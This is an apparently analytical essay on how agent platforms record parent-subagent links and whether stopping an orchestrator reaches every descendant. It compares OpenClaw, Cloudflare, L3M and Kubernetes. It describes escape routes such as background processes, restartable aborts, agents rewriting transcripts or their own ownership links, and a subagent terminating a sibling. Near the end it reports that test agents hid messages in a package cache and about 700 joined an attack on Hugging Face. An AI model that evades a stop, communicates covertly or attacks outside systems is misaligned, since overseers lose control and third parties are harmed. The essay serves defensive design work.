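Every OpenClaw agent has a *session*, which holds its conversation. When one agent launches another, the Gateway records the parent with the child's session. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes three fields that identify the parent:

| Field | Contents | Nearest Kubernetes equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| `spawnedBy` | The key of the immediate parent | The owner's name |
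| `spawnedBySessionId` | The exact parent session | The owner's UID |
| `parentSessionLifecycleRevision` | The parent session's revision at launch | None |

A user can reset a session without changing its ID, so the third field, the revision, distinguishes the session before the reset from the session after it. Kubernetes doesn't need such a field because a replacement object always gets a new UID.

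OpenClaw documents these fields as a check on access to memory. Suppose a user resets O, the orchestrator of the database job, while O is launching C. The Gateway may still create C, but C's link refers to O's earlier revision, so C cannot use the memory it would have inherited. Someone has to launch C again from the current session. Unlike a missing owner in Kubernetes, an outdated link removes only some of the child's access and leaves it running.

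OpenClaw stops sub-agents using a registry of *runs*, where a run is one execution of an agent on a task. According to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, every new entry records the child's agent and original session. If an operator selects a run whose recorded session conflicts with the one now using the same key, the Gateway leaves the current session alone and returns `found: true, killed: false`. Kubernetes similarly compares UIDs to avoid mistaking a new object for an earlier one with the same name.

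Cloudflare links parents and children in both directions. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes a registry that lets a parent list the subagents it has launched, with the class, name and creation time of each. Each child also has a `parentPath`, which lists its ancestors from the top down. D's path would contain O and then A, so a program could find O, the top of the job, without looking up A first. In Kubernetes, the same search takes one lookup per generation.

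The path identifies ancestors by class and name and has no equivalent of a UID. If a program deletes a subagent called "researcher" and creates another with the same name, the children of both would have the same path. An investigator might be able to tell the two subagents apart by their creation times in the parent's registry, but those times are a weak basis for automatic deletion.

Only the top-level agent is an independent *Durable Object*, Cloudflare's term for a program instance with its own lasting storage. Its subagents run on the same machine, each with a separate database. A network failure should therefore not separate a running subagent from its parent.

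*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) stores the link between parent and child outside both agents. A group of agents shares a Git repository called a *hub*, which contains a ledger of every agent, its parent and the permissions it received. Ordinary agents cannot write to the ledger. An agent's name also extends its parent's, so if O were `o`, A would be `o/a` and D would be `o/a/d`. A program could find all of A's descendants by searching for names that begin with `o/a/`.

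The ledger is append-only, so an investigator could still read that A launched D after somebody has stopped the whole database job. Kubernetes loses that information when it deletes the records. But an agent's parent in L3M can never change, so a team could not assign D to a new orchestrator after A failed. Kubernetes allows this through adoption. In L3M, the team would have to launch a replacement for D under the new orchestrator.

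### Which events stop the descendants

In OpenClaw, whether the subagents stop depends on the exact command:

| Event | Effect on the agents below |
|---|---|
| Stop on one run of the parent | Cancels that run's children and their descendants |
| `chat.abort` with a run's ID | The same |
| `chat.abort` without a run's ID | None |
| `/stop` in the parent's chat | Cancels the active tree below the parent |
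| `sessions.abort` for the whole session | Requests cancellation of all descendants |
| Reset of the parent's conversation | Cancels unfinished subagents |
| The parent finishes, times out or yields (pauses its turn) | None |

A program that calls `chat.abort` without the ID would interrupt O while A, B, C, D and E kept working. The narrower commands are still useful because a session can contain several unrelated pieces of work, and these commands can stop one run without affecting the others.

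The last row of the table means that OpenClaw creates orphaned agents by design. If O reaches its time limit while B is copying data, B continues. This suits a long copy, but a time limit on each agent then doesn't limit the whole tree. An example configuration in the documentation gives every subagent 900 seconds (15 minutes) by default and lets agents launch others to a depth of two. With the same time limit and OpenClaw's standard maximum depth of five, if each agent launched the next just before its own time ran out, the fifth would finish about 75 minutes after the first had started, though none had run for more than 15.

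A stop can also undo itself if the platform cancels only what is running at that moment. Consider this sequence:

1. O launches C and pauses until C reports back.
2. C finishes, and the Gateway stores its result for delivery to O.
3. The operator stops O.
4. The Gateway delivers C's result, which wakes O and starts it working again.

OpenClaw prevents step 4 by cancelling the pending delivery as part of the stop, but C's result can still be read. Much the same happens in Kubernetes when a user deletes a Pod but keeps its ReplicaSet.

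Subagents interrupted by a Gateway restart can resume in their old sessions if the Gateway can confirm that the person who authorised them still has that authority, but subagents that somebody explicitly stopped remain stopped. In both cases the process is gone and the task is unfinished, so the platform has to store why each run ended.

On Cloudflare, a parent can call `abortSubAgent` to end a running child and keep its storage, or `deleteSubAgent` to end the child and wipe its storage. Both calls also apply to all of the child's descendants.

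An abort lasts only until something calls the child again. Suppose an operator's program aborts A. If O then contacts A for a progress report, the call to `subAgent()` restarts A with its stored data. A developer can use the `onBeforeSubAgent` hook to refuse outside requests before they restart a child, for instance if the team has marked the child as stopped. The hook covers only requests that arrive through the parent's web address, so O's own code would need the same check.

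A subagent can schedule a task for later, and the top-level agent wakes the subagent when the task is due. Cloudflare says that `destroy()`, which a subagent calls to remove itself, cancels these schedules, but does not say that an abort does. An aborted subagent with a task due at 03:00 may therefore start again at that time. A team that wants the abort to last should cancel the schedule first.

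L3M's equivalent of a lasting stop is to *retire* an agent. Retiring deletes the agent's working directory and permission record, so that nothing can run as that agent again. If the agent has descendants, L3M retires the deepest ones first. For the database job, it would retire D and E first, then A, B and C, and finally O.

Eisenach and colleagues do not explain this order, but it makes recovery simple. If the procedure fails halfway, every remaining agent still has its parent, so an operator can retire O again. But A keeps its permissions while L3M retires D and E, so A might launch F in the meantime. The paper describes no step to prevent this. Foreground deletion in Kubernetes at least sets a deletion timestamp that a launch service can check.

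L3M also lets whoever grants an agent's permissions limit how long its children last. The permission to launch agents has three levels: `off`, `drive` and `persist`. An agent with `drive` can start children within a single call, and L3M retires them when that call returns. D and E could work this way if A waited for both halves of the code. B's long copy would need an orchestrator with `persist`, because B might have to keep running after the call that launched it returns.

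### Work that a cascade misses

A subagent can start work that is not a subagent, which in OpenClaw is often a shell command. Suppose B starts a program to copy the database, and B then writes its report and finishes while the program is still running. Stopping O's run also ends that program, even though B has already finished. However, if B started it with `background: true`, OpenClaw treats the command as independent and the copy continues.

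This option is reasonable for a web server that a user wants to keep running. But an emergency stop can miss background commands, because the agent that starts a command can choose the setting. An operator who wants to end everything would have to look for those commands separately.

Cloudflare has an equivalent gap for *workflows*, which are longer jobs that an agent can start. When a subagent starts a workflow, the record of it goes into the subagent's own database. Cloudflare warns that parent agents "do not automatically list or control" these workflows. For O to stop a workflow that B started, the developer has to write a method on B that terminates it, and O has to call that method.

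The safe sequence is to terminate the workflow, confirm that it has ended and then delete B. If O deleted B first, the record of the workflow would disappear with B's database, and the workflow might continue with nothing in the agent tree pointing to it. If O aborted B first, the record would survive, but O would have to restart B to reach the method that terminates the workflow. Kubernetes can enforce this order with a finalizer, as in the earlier example of the rented disk, but on Cloudflare the developer has to write it into the program.

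A cascade can also fail partway through. OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, and `/stop` shows how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. For the database job, the reply might report four stopped and one failed. The operator can then list the remaining runs and try again. This is more useful than the early "Success" that Kubernetes returns for a background deletion. Similarly, if OpenClaw cannot cancel every subagent during a conversation reset, it reports a failure and does not clear the conversation.

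A failed launch can also leave a subagent behind. The Gateway may start a child but be unable to confirm its registration. It then tries to cancel the child. If that fails, it returns an error with the child's identifiers and makes at most one more tracked attempt to cancel it. If the Gateway still cannot confirm that the child has stopped, the child continues to count toward the parent's quota so that the parent cannot launch a replacement and exceed its limit unnoticed.

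Those quotas permit very large trees. By default, each session can have five active subagents, and agents can launch others down to the fifth level. If every agent used its full allowance, one main agent would have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents below it. The limits apply per session and do not cap the total for the Gateway, unlike the platform-wide ceilings that Reid and colleagues recommended. Few real jobs would come near this number, but trees can grow large enough that an operator cannot rely on finding leftover subagents by hand.

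### Stopping an agent without erasing its records

In Kubernetes, a user normally stops a Pod for good by deleting its record. The three agent platforms separate these two actions:

| | Kubernetes | OpenClaw | Cloudflare Agents | L3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the link is | In the dependent's record, with the owner's UID | With the child's session, and in a registry of runs | In the parent's registry and the child's `parentPath` | In a ledger in the shared hub, and in the agent's name |
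| What triggers the cascade | Deletion of the owner's record | Certain stop commands, or a conversation reset | A call to abort or delete the parent | Retirement of the parent |
| Order | Background: the owner's record goes first. Foreground: the dependents' records go first | No order documented | No order documented | Deepest agent first |
| What survives a stop | No records, unless the user chose orphaning | Results and transcripts, and commands started in the background | After an abort, all stored data | The log, inbox and finished work |
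| How to erase more | Deletion has already done it | Separate clean-up settings | Delete instead of abort | *Collect* the agent later |

The nearest thing to a stop without erasure in Agent Sandbox is suspension, which removes an agent's Pod and keeps its files.

L3M separates the steps most carefully. Retiring an agent takes away its ability to act, and *collecting* it later removes most of its memory:

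| Part of the agent | After retirement | After collection |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory and permissions | Gone | Gone |
| Inbox, and its own copy of its instructions | Kept | Gone |
| Branches containing its work | Kept | Kept |
| Log of everything it did | Kept | Kept |
| Entry in the ledger of parents | Kept | Kept |

This separation makes an emergency stop easier to order. An operator who suspects that A is damaging the code can retire it at once, then read its log to find out what happened. If stopping A also erased the log, the operator would have to choose between acting quickly and preserving the evidence. If D had correctly converted half of its files before the stop, those changes would also still be on its branch in L3M.

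Anything a platform keeps after stopping an agent may also let the agent start again. Cloudflare's abort is the weakest at preventing this, because an ordinary call restarts the agent. In OpenClaw, a cancelled run stays cancelled, but a parent can continue the child's session with a new message. L3M retires an agent permanently. A platform that copied only the record-keeping, without a lasting mark that forbids a restart, would make its stops less reliable.

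Keeping records also uses storage and creates privacy risks. The transcripts of B's work might contain customer data from the database it was copying. An advantage of Kubernetes' approach is that someone who deletes a job does not accidentally leave such records in the cluster.

### What L3M's proofs cover

L3M's developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Eisenach and colleagues use Lean to prove properties of specific checks in the program. One theorem is that a child's permissions at launch never exceed its parent's. Others concern which files an agent can reach and which actions need review.

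None of the listed theorems covers retiring a subtree. Two narrower ones concern an agent's lifetime. `lifetimeRetires_iff_done` is about the background program that retires agents whose lifetime is over, and `drive_plans_are_driven_retireOnExit` is about the limit that the `drive` permission places on children. Neither proves that retiring O also retires A, B, C, D and E, or that no new agent appears during the process. The evaluation doesn't test this either, because it measures success on programming tasks and the cost of reviewing commands.

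A theorem about budgets does limit the harm if retirement fails. L3M measures a budget in calls to the language model, and a parent has to lend part of its own budget to each child. For one round of loans, the theorem states that

$$
\sum_i c_i + a \leq p
$$

where $c_i$ is the limit given to child $i$, $a$ is what the parent still has available and $p$ is the parent's own limit. Suppose A has a limit of 200 calls and lends 60 each to D and E. It then has at most 80 left. If L3M retired A but somehow missed D and E, the two could make no more than 120 calls between them, including any they lent to agents of their own.

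The proof covers only one round of loans. A whole run, with later loans and repayments, would need a further proof. A limit on model calls also doesn't limit running time. D could use one call to start a command that runs for hours, although L3M limits how long commands can run in its sandbox.

Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover individual checks and that they argue for the whole system's safety without proving it. L3M is therefore good evidence that a platform can limit what a forgotten subagent may do, but the only evidence it offers that a stop reaches every subagent is a description of the design.

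### Tests of stops in three coding agents

Documentation describes what a stop should do, but *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens in three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers, from Nankai and Tsinghua universities, listed 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for an equivalent of each in current agents. They then ran thirteen experiments on 25 of the mechanisms, and one experiment included stopping a task.

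Each run used a new container with no route to the internet. All three programs used the same language model, `gpt-6.1-sol`, so differences between them came from the software around the model. The researchers fixed the versions and tested three permission modes separately, from the default to one that bypasses permission checks. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls directly, which showed what the software allows regardless of the model's behavior.

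Li and colleagues judged the results from the state of the container, including its list of running processes, and not from the agent's messages. For a test of stopping, this is the most important part of the design. The results were the same in five out of five runs for each program:

| Program and version | Can it stop a task? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | Yes, with a tool called TaskStop | It reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running |
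| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | Yes | It stopped the task by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | No | It could list background processes but had no tool to stop them |

The fault in Claude Code comes from what a task's ID refers to. To run a command, a coding agent usually starts a *shell*, a small program that then starts the command itself:

```
Claude Code
└── shell                  (the task's ID refers to this)
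    └── database copy      (the work itself)
```

Ending the shell may not end the copy. If the copy survives, the operating system makes *init*, the first process on the machine, its new parent, which overwrites the link to the shell. Somebody who finds the copy later can't tell from its parent which agent started it. A Kubernetes owner reference, by contrast, still identifies the owner after the owner has been deleted.

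Gemini CLI's IDs also refer to the shell, not the command. The researchers' survey of operating-system mechanisms includes the clean-up of orphaned processes, and they found that both Claude Code and Gemini CLI leave background processes behind. They recommend task IDs that cover a process and all its descendants, and a stop signal with a grace period. Kubernetes provides something close to this for a whole Pod. If each agent ran in its own Pod, deleting the Pod would end the agent and everything else in the container, but an operator couldn't use this to stop one task and keep the agent running.

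Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Li and colleagues tested particular versions and notified the vendors, who may since have changed their platforms. The test also appears to concern background commands rather than trees of subagents, so it does not show whether stopping A in Claude Code would stop D and E. But if a platform loses track of a command one level down, there is little reason to trust it to keep track of agents two levels down.

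Other experiments in the series show what a leftover process or subagent could access. In all 45 runs that compared a subagent with its parent, the subagent could write outside the project's folder exactly when its parent could. An orphaned subagent would therefore have as much access to files as its orchestrator had, whereas L3M lets a parent grant less. In all three programs, a process could also read the environment variables of the same user's other processes. These variables often include API keys, so a leftover process could read the credentials of an agent launched after it.

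Li and colleagues also tested the agents' own records, which an operator might use to reconstruct a launch tree. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. When the researchers added a forged message to a saved session, each of the three programs accepted it as a message from the user in all eight runs. A list of launches stored in such a transcript would be poor evidence of which subagents exist. Subagents' reports would be poor evidence too. In Codex CLI, a subagent could include a false sender line that looked identical to a real one, so an orchestrator might record that D had finished when the message came from E. The researchers did not measure whether the false line misled the model.

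Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, have reported that it showed "Stopped" for a subagent that was still running and, in another case, "Working" for a subagent that had finished. These user reports do not establish how often either error occurs. The first error is more dangerous because an operator who sees "Stopped" has no reason to look further. The second could make a clean-up program wait for an agent that has already finished.

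A stored status can become wrong whenever a process changes and nothing updates the record. Instead of storing a status, L3M works out whether an agent is running, asleep or done from the ledger, the agent's records and the session's lock. OpenClaw applies a time limit when a run has no recorded end and the Gateway cannot verify that anything is still executing it. The run stops counting as active after two hours, or after its own time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer. OpenClaw warns that these counts do not prove that a process is alive. A run that has dropped out of the count may also still have a process behind it, which only a check of the machine itself would find.

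## Who may set an ownership link or order a stop

Stopping a job through its launch tree works only if the links in the tree are correct. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when permission checks were off. An agent that could rewrite its ownership link in the same way could prevent a stop from reaching it.

### What an edit to the link can do

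Suppose the six agents of the database job have records in a Kubernetes cluster, and some program is allowed to update D's record but not delete it. The program can still get the record deleted by replacing its owner reference to A with a reference to an owner that does not exist.

The program could also protect D from the cascading deletion of A by removing D's reference or adding a second owner from outside the job. It could also delay a foreground deletion of A by setting `blockOwnerDeletion: true` on D's reference. The delay would be indefinite if D's record had a finalizer that nobody removed.

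Making O the owner of an object also lets everyone who can delete O delete that object. The user needs permission to delete only O's record. The garbage collector sends the later delete requests itself, so the API server never checks whether the user could have deleted A or D directly.

### The Kubernetes permission rules

By default, Kubernetes treats an owner reference as an ordinary part of the dependent's record, and anyone who may update the record may change the reference. An optional plugin, `OwnerReferencesPermissionEnforcement`, is stricter. It is an *admission controller*, a piece of code in the API server that examines a request after the server has checked the sender's identity and permissions but before it saves the change. According to Kubernetes' documentation for version 1.36, the plugin has two requirements:

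- To change an object's `ownerReferences`, a user needs permission to delete that object, which is the dependent.
- To change `blockOwnerDeletion` in a reference, a user needs permission to update the `finalizers` subresource of the owner. A *subresource* is a part of an object that has its own permissions.

The first requirement stops a user from turning permission to update D into permission to delete it. The second makes sense because a blocking reference has much the same effect as a finalizer on the owner, and anyone allowed to edit A's finalizers can already delay A's removal.

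According to the Kubernetes API reference, the second requirement is instead "delete" permission on the owner, and the server will otherwise reject the request with error 422. The plugin's own documentation is probably more accurate. *re-add /finalizers subresource RBAC* (chrischdi, 2024) restored Cluster API's permission to update the `/finalizers` subresource because clusters with the plugin enabled require it. If the plugin's documentation is right, a launch service could make every subagent block its owner's removal without having permission to delete orchestrators.

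Version 1.36 does not enable the plugin by default. An administrator has to add it with the API server's `--enable-admission-plugins` setting. The Kubernetes page on owners and dependents describes the restriction on `blockOwnerDeletion` without mentioning that it is optional, so a developer could easily rely on a protection that the cluster lacks.

| Action | Permissions needed by default | Permissions needed with the plugin |
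|---|---|---|
| Change D's owner references | Update D | Update D and delete D |
| Make D block A's removal | Update D | Update D, delete D and update A's finalizers |
| Delete A, and D through the cascade | Delete A | Delete A |

Even with the plugin, a user needs permission over the new owner only if the reference is a blocking one. This left a gap in older versions of Kubernetes. In the discussion with Yu, Ben Browning, whose team had lost objects because of a reference to an owner in another namespace, argued that any user who could view an object could get it deleted by creating another object with carefully chosen owner references and waiting for the collector. Jordan Liggitt replied that an owner reference does not cause the deletion of the owner, so the objects at risk were the owner's other dependents. The plugin would probably not have prevented this, because users can often delete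 the objects they create. The fix in version 1.20 instead corrected how the collector keeps track of absent owners.

Tying the link to permission to delete creates a more basic problem for agents. A team might reasonably let D delete its own record when it finishes. If D could also update the record, the plugin would let D remove its reference to A and keep running after a stop. The rule suits data, where deletion is usually the worst outcome.

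Agent Sandbox avoids this by default because Pods made from its templates get no Kubernetes credentials. A team that gives its agents credentials could add a rule through `ValidatingAdmissionPolicy`, which lets administrators write their own checks for the API server. The rule could reject any change to an agent's owner references unless the request comes from the launch service. It would also have to allow requests from the garbage collector, which removes references during orphaning deletion.

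Kubernetes has no built-in rule against creating a dependent for an owner whose deletion has begun, but a default admission controller does reject new objects in a namespace that is being deleted. If each job had its own namespace, an operator could delete the namespace in an emergency, and the API server would then reject any new subagents in it.

### A formal rule for stopping agents

Kubernetes permissions apply to users and programs in general. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) asks more specifically which agents should be able to stop which others. Its model contains a set of agents, including a root, and links from parents to children. Each agent has capabilities, such as `spawn` (launch a child) and `kill` (terminate one). When an agent launches a child, the child is added to the model with a link from its parent.

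Cai and colleagues assume that every agent except the root has exactly one parent. They reason that sharing a subagent between parents would be impractical because a session belongs to a single conversation, such as a WhatsApp chat. If every agent is also reachable from the root, the links form a single tree. The database job fits this model, with O as the root. The model excludes a subagent shared by two orchestrators, which Kubernetes can represent with two owner references.

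In slightly simplified notation, the default rule for termination is

$$
\text{Terminate}(x, y) \Rightarrow \text{kill} \in \kappa(x) \land \big(\text{parent}(x, y) \lor x = r\big)
$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the set of $x$'s capabilities, $\text{parent}(x, y)$ means that $x$ launched $y$, and $r$ is the root. An agent may terminate another only if it has the `kill` capability and is either the other agent's direct parent or the root. A platform can override the rule by explicitly authorising a particular agent.

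The paper's paraphrase of the rule is broader than the formula. Under the paraphrase, the direct parent and the root "may terminate any of their descendants". The two versions are equivalent for the root, but the formula lets any other agent terminate only its children, while the paraphrase also lets it terminate its grandchildren and everything below them.

If A crashes, both versions leave O as the only agent that may stop D. B, C and E have no authority over D, because none of them launched it or is the root. The two versions diverge if the tree is one level deeper, as when D has launched another agent, G, or when O is itself a subagent of a main agent, M:

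| Situation | Who may act under the formula | Who may act under the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A has crashed, and D needs stopping | O | O |
| A and O have both crashed, and D needs stopping | No agent | No agent |
| D has launched G and crashed, and G needs stopping | O | O and A |
| O works for M, A has crashed, and D needs stopping | M | M and O |

In the last case, the formula prevents O from stopping an agent that is doing part of O's own job. M would have to stop it, though M might be supervising a dozen unrelated jobs and have no reason to notice. A platform should therefore adopt the broader version, so that when one agent crashes, the agents above it keep their authority over those below.

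Neither version helps if O has authority over D but no record that D exists. The model also covers how agents are created and connected but not how they fail, and it has no procedure for giving D a new parent. The person who started the job is not one of the agents in the model, so an operator's right to stop everything has to come from the platform. That right becomes essential when both A and O have crashed.

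### A subagent that stopped its sibling

Cai and colleagues examined the open-source agent frameworks OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. In the version of OpenClaw they tested, one subagent terminated another that was still working on its task. The same parent had launched both and had not authorised the termination. In the database job, this would be like B stopping C. The danger is greater if the second subagent checks the first one's work, because someone who gained control of the first could remove the check.

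The researchers repeated their tests with models from five more companies: MiniMax M2.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. They report that the weaknesses they had found in OpenClaw appeared with all five. They do not report the number of attempts, so the results show that the termination is possible with each model but not how reliably it works. The results still support their conclusion that changing the model does not fix the fault. A newer model might refuse such an instruction more often, but a refusal is weaker protection than a permission check that applies regardless of how the model responds.

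The attack did not apply to Hermes or Agent Zero because neither offers the persistent subagents it requires. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the frameworks having fewer features, not to better access control. If either framework added such subagents without a rule about who may stop whom, it could acquire the same weakness.

### The proposed capability registry

The proposed remedy is an *Agent Capability Registry*, a central record of what each agent may do. When an agent launches a child, it registers the child's capabilities and the tools its role requires. A parent cannot grant anything it does not have, and nobody can change an entry afterwards. A separate component intercepts each action and blocks it unless the registry permits it. Terminating an agent requires a parent-child link, so B's attempt to stop C would fail.

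Cai and colleagues also describe a softer version, in which the registry holds the request and asks the siblings' parent to confirm it. This could work for B and C while O is running. But if A had crashed and E asked to stop D, the request would wait indefinitely because A could not answer.

According to the registry's soundness theorem, enforcement by the registry limits every agent except the root to its registered tools and to the operations on other agents that are among its registered capabilities. The theorem follows almost directly from its main assumption, that every action passes through the component that checks the registry. The paper gives no separate proof and reports no test of a working registry.

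That assumption would be hard to satisfy on a real machine. If an agent may use an unrestricted shell, it might be able to end another agent's process through the operating system, and the registry would classify this as permitted shell use. The theorem also does not protect against a badly chosen entry or a root agent that an attacker controls.

Each permission to terminate names a particular child, but A's registry entry becomes fixed when O launches A, before D and E exist, so A could never receive permission to stop them. The registry could instead give A a general permission to stop its children and look up the current links each time A tries to stop one. The paper seems to allow this, since its registry checks capabilities together with the links between agents.

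The registry's condition for `kill` also omits the exception for the root. If the condition also applied to O, no agent could stop D after A crashed. Because entries are permanent, a replacement for A could not take over A's authority to stop D and E. Permanent entries protect against an agent that tries to expand its own powers, but they make recovery from a crash depend entirely on the root or a human operator.

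### Who writes the lineage in OpenClaw and L3M

In the registry, the parent supplies its child's entry, while in OpenClaw the Gateway server does the equivalent job. OpenClaw calls the parent's key, session and revision "host-owned facts". An agent cannot supply them as arguments when it launches a child, and a request to edit a session cannot change them. If a child's parent has been reset, resetting the child keeps the outdated link, so the child cannot regain access to its parent's memory that way.

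OpenClaw also treats missing links cautiously. A child session created before the Gateway recorded complete links inherits no memory until somebody relaunches it. In Kubernetes, an object with no owner reference keeps all its permissions and is exempt from cascading deletion. OpenClaw's approach is safer for agents because a gap in the record at least reduces what an agent can do.

In L3M, the program that carries out the model's requests, called the *harness*, writes the ledger of agents and their parents. A parent or a human writes each agent's *grant*, the record of its permissions. At each launch, the harness checks the child's requested permissions against the parent's entry in the ledger. One of the system's theorems is that no agent can issue itself a grant.

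Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge one exception. An agent with the `wild` permission can use a shell outside the sandbox and could edit both the ledger and its own grant with a single command. Under the default settings, only a review of the command could prevent this. Protecting the lineage therefore depends on a human not giving `wild` to an agent that might misuse it.

L3M also handles A's crash better than the formula in Cai and colleagues' model. An L3M agent is a name and a set of stored records, which remain when its process crashes, so O could still retire A, and L3M would retire D and E too. O needs authority only over A, its own child, because the harness follows the links from A to D and E.

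### Whether an agent should change its own owner

There is a reasonable case for letting an agent change its owner. Suppose O crashes when B has almost finished copying the database, and a clean-up program is about to delete the whole job. B may be the only agent that has enough information to judge that the copy is worth finishing. Letting B attach itself to another orchestrator, P, would save hours of work.

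An owner link is useful in an emergency because it lets somebody stop B without B's cooperation. If B had permission to change its own owner, it could use that permission to escape when it has misunderstood its task or is following an attacker's instructions. The platform cannot reliably tell whether B has a good reason for the change by asking B. L3M's design includes the principle that nobody who can author an action should also authorise it. Under that principle, B could request a new owner, but the launch service would make the change only if somebody else authorised it.

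An order to move an agent to a new owner should come from an agent above both the old owner and the new one, or from a human operator. O could move D from A to B, since stopping O later would still stop D. A could not order this move, because it has no authority over B. Neither O nor A could move D to P, which is in a different job, because stopping O would no longer stop D. The launch service should also refuse a new owner that is below the agent being moved, since that would create a circle of ownership.

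After O's crash, no agent in the job has authority to move B, so the operator has to decide. The clean-up program could wait a fixed period, say ten minutes, while the operator considers B's request. B should not be able to extend that period, because it could then postpone the stop indefinitely without changing its owner.

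## Should every agent platform keep an ownership graph?

Rules about who may edit an ownership link matter only if the link is worth keeping. The case for requiring one on every agent platform rests on four premises:

1. A subagent should stop with its orchestrator unless someone responsible has decided otherwise.
2. The platform can record every launch.
3. Ending a subagent's record ends its work and its authority.
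4. Stopping a subagent is safer than letting it continue.

Each of the four has exceptions, so a platform with an ownership graph can't promise that stopping an orchestrator reclaims everything it launched, and has to make a narrower promise.

### Who decides that a subagent may continue

A subagent usually does part of its orchestrator's job. Once O is gone, nobody will read C's documentation or correct D's mistakes, but C and D still cost money and hold credentials. That is a good reason to stop them by default. A default leaves room for exceptions when work is useful without O, as B's database copy is. The disagreement is about who may make those exceptions, and when.

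In Kubernetes, the person who deletes the owner decides at the moment of deletion. Temporal, a platform for long multi-step programs called workflows, puts the decision much earlier. A workflow can start child workflows, and Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* gives three settings for what happens to a child when its parent completes, fails or times out:

- **Terminate**, the default, ends the child by force and gives it no chance to clean up.
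- **Request Cancel** asks the child to stop, and the child can clean up first.
- **Abandon** leaves the child running.

Each child can have its own policy. In the Ruby example in Temporal's *Child Workflows*, the parent passes the policy in the call that starts the child. If O launched B with Abandon and the others with Terminate, only B would outlive O.

Amazon's Simple Workflow Service (SWF) has the same three options but sets them on the parent. According to Amazon, a developer chooses a default when registering a type of workflow, which a setting on an individual workflow can override.

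| | Kubernetes | Temporal | Amazon SWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Whoever deletes the owner | The parent's code | Whoever registers the parent's type or starts the parent |
| When | At deletion | When the parent starts the child | Before the parent runs |
| What the choice covers | All the owner's dependents | One child | All the parent's children |
| What puts it into effect | Deletion of the owner's record | The parent completes, fails or times out | Somebody terminates the parent, or it times out |

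Temporal's approach has two advantages for agents. At launch, the orchestrator has information that an operator may lack hours later, such as whether the copy is useful by itself. The stored policy also applies when the parent fails, whereas in Kubernetes a crash deletes nothing, so nobody chooses a policy.

But a developer normally sets a Temporal policy in code that colleagues can review. On an agent platform, a language model might choose the setting at runtime. An orchestrator following an attacker's instructions could launch all five subagents with Abandon, and they would all keep running after it stopped. An orchestrator acting alone is therefore not the "someone responsible" that the premise requires.

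Temporal also applies the same policy regardless of why the parent ended, according to a reply in *Parent and child workflow close policy*, a thread on its community forum. This suits agents poorly, as does Kubernetes' default policy, because a normal finish and an emergency stop may call for different treatment.

When an orchestrator finishes or crashes, a platform could apply the setting chosen at launch within limits the team has approved. An operator who deliberately stops an orchestrator would choose again, and that choice would override every Abandon setting on the agents below the orchestrator. Under these rules, stopping agents by default is sound.

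### Where one organisation's graph ends

A launch service can record every agent it launches, but not work that starts some other way, such as the shell commands that outlived their tasks in Li and colleagues' tests, or the workflows that Cloudflare's parent agents do not list. A team can close some of these routes by letting agents start programs only through the service, but this makes the agents less useful.

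Organisational boundaries set a firmer limit. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Applied to an ownership graph, the tiers look like this:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What one organisation's graph can cover | What a complete stop also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | Every agent launched through its platform | Nothing from outside |
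| Federated | Several organisations, under agreed rules | Its own agents, and its requests to partners | A partner that has agreed to act on stop requests |
| Open | Each organisation governs its own, with no common authority | Its own agents, and its requests to strangers | Voluntary cooperation, because nobody can enforce a shutdown across deployments |

Suppose O hires a testing company's agent, T, which launches two subagents on the company's own platform. The software team's graph can include the request to T, but it can include the two subagents only if the company reports them. Even then, the team has no permission to delete their records. Reid and colleagues describe this as normal at a boundary between organisations, where each keeps its own logs, identities and monitoring, and these are not connected by default.

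To trace faults, they propose a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log in which each participant signs the records of its own agents' actions. An investigator could later follow the work from O to T's subagents. Stopping those subagents also requires the testing company to have promised to stop them when asked. Even a prompt stop would not undo a purchase T had already made from somebody else.

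*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes including ownership information with each delegated task. Each delegation would include its parent, the scope of the authority passed on, an expiry time and terms for revocation, including when the recipient belongs to another organisation. T would then receive the information needed to attach its subagents to O's job, but revocation would still depend on the testing company honouring it. The proposal is a draft with only a conceptual evaluation.

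A team may also cross a boundary without noticing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system built for human customers. If a customer sends an AI agent instead, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern. The boundary can even exist within one company, because Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, down to a single team.

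A platform can therefore plausibly record every launch within one organisation that controls how its agents start programs. Recording launches across organisations depends more on contracts than on software.

### Agents that take orders from agents they never launched

Even a complete record of launches may leave out the relationships that matter most. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on the investigation over six days at OpenAI.

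OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel to attempt ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same package repository. Some agents found they could create directories in the repository's cache and use the directory names as messages. Roughly 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

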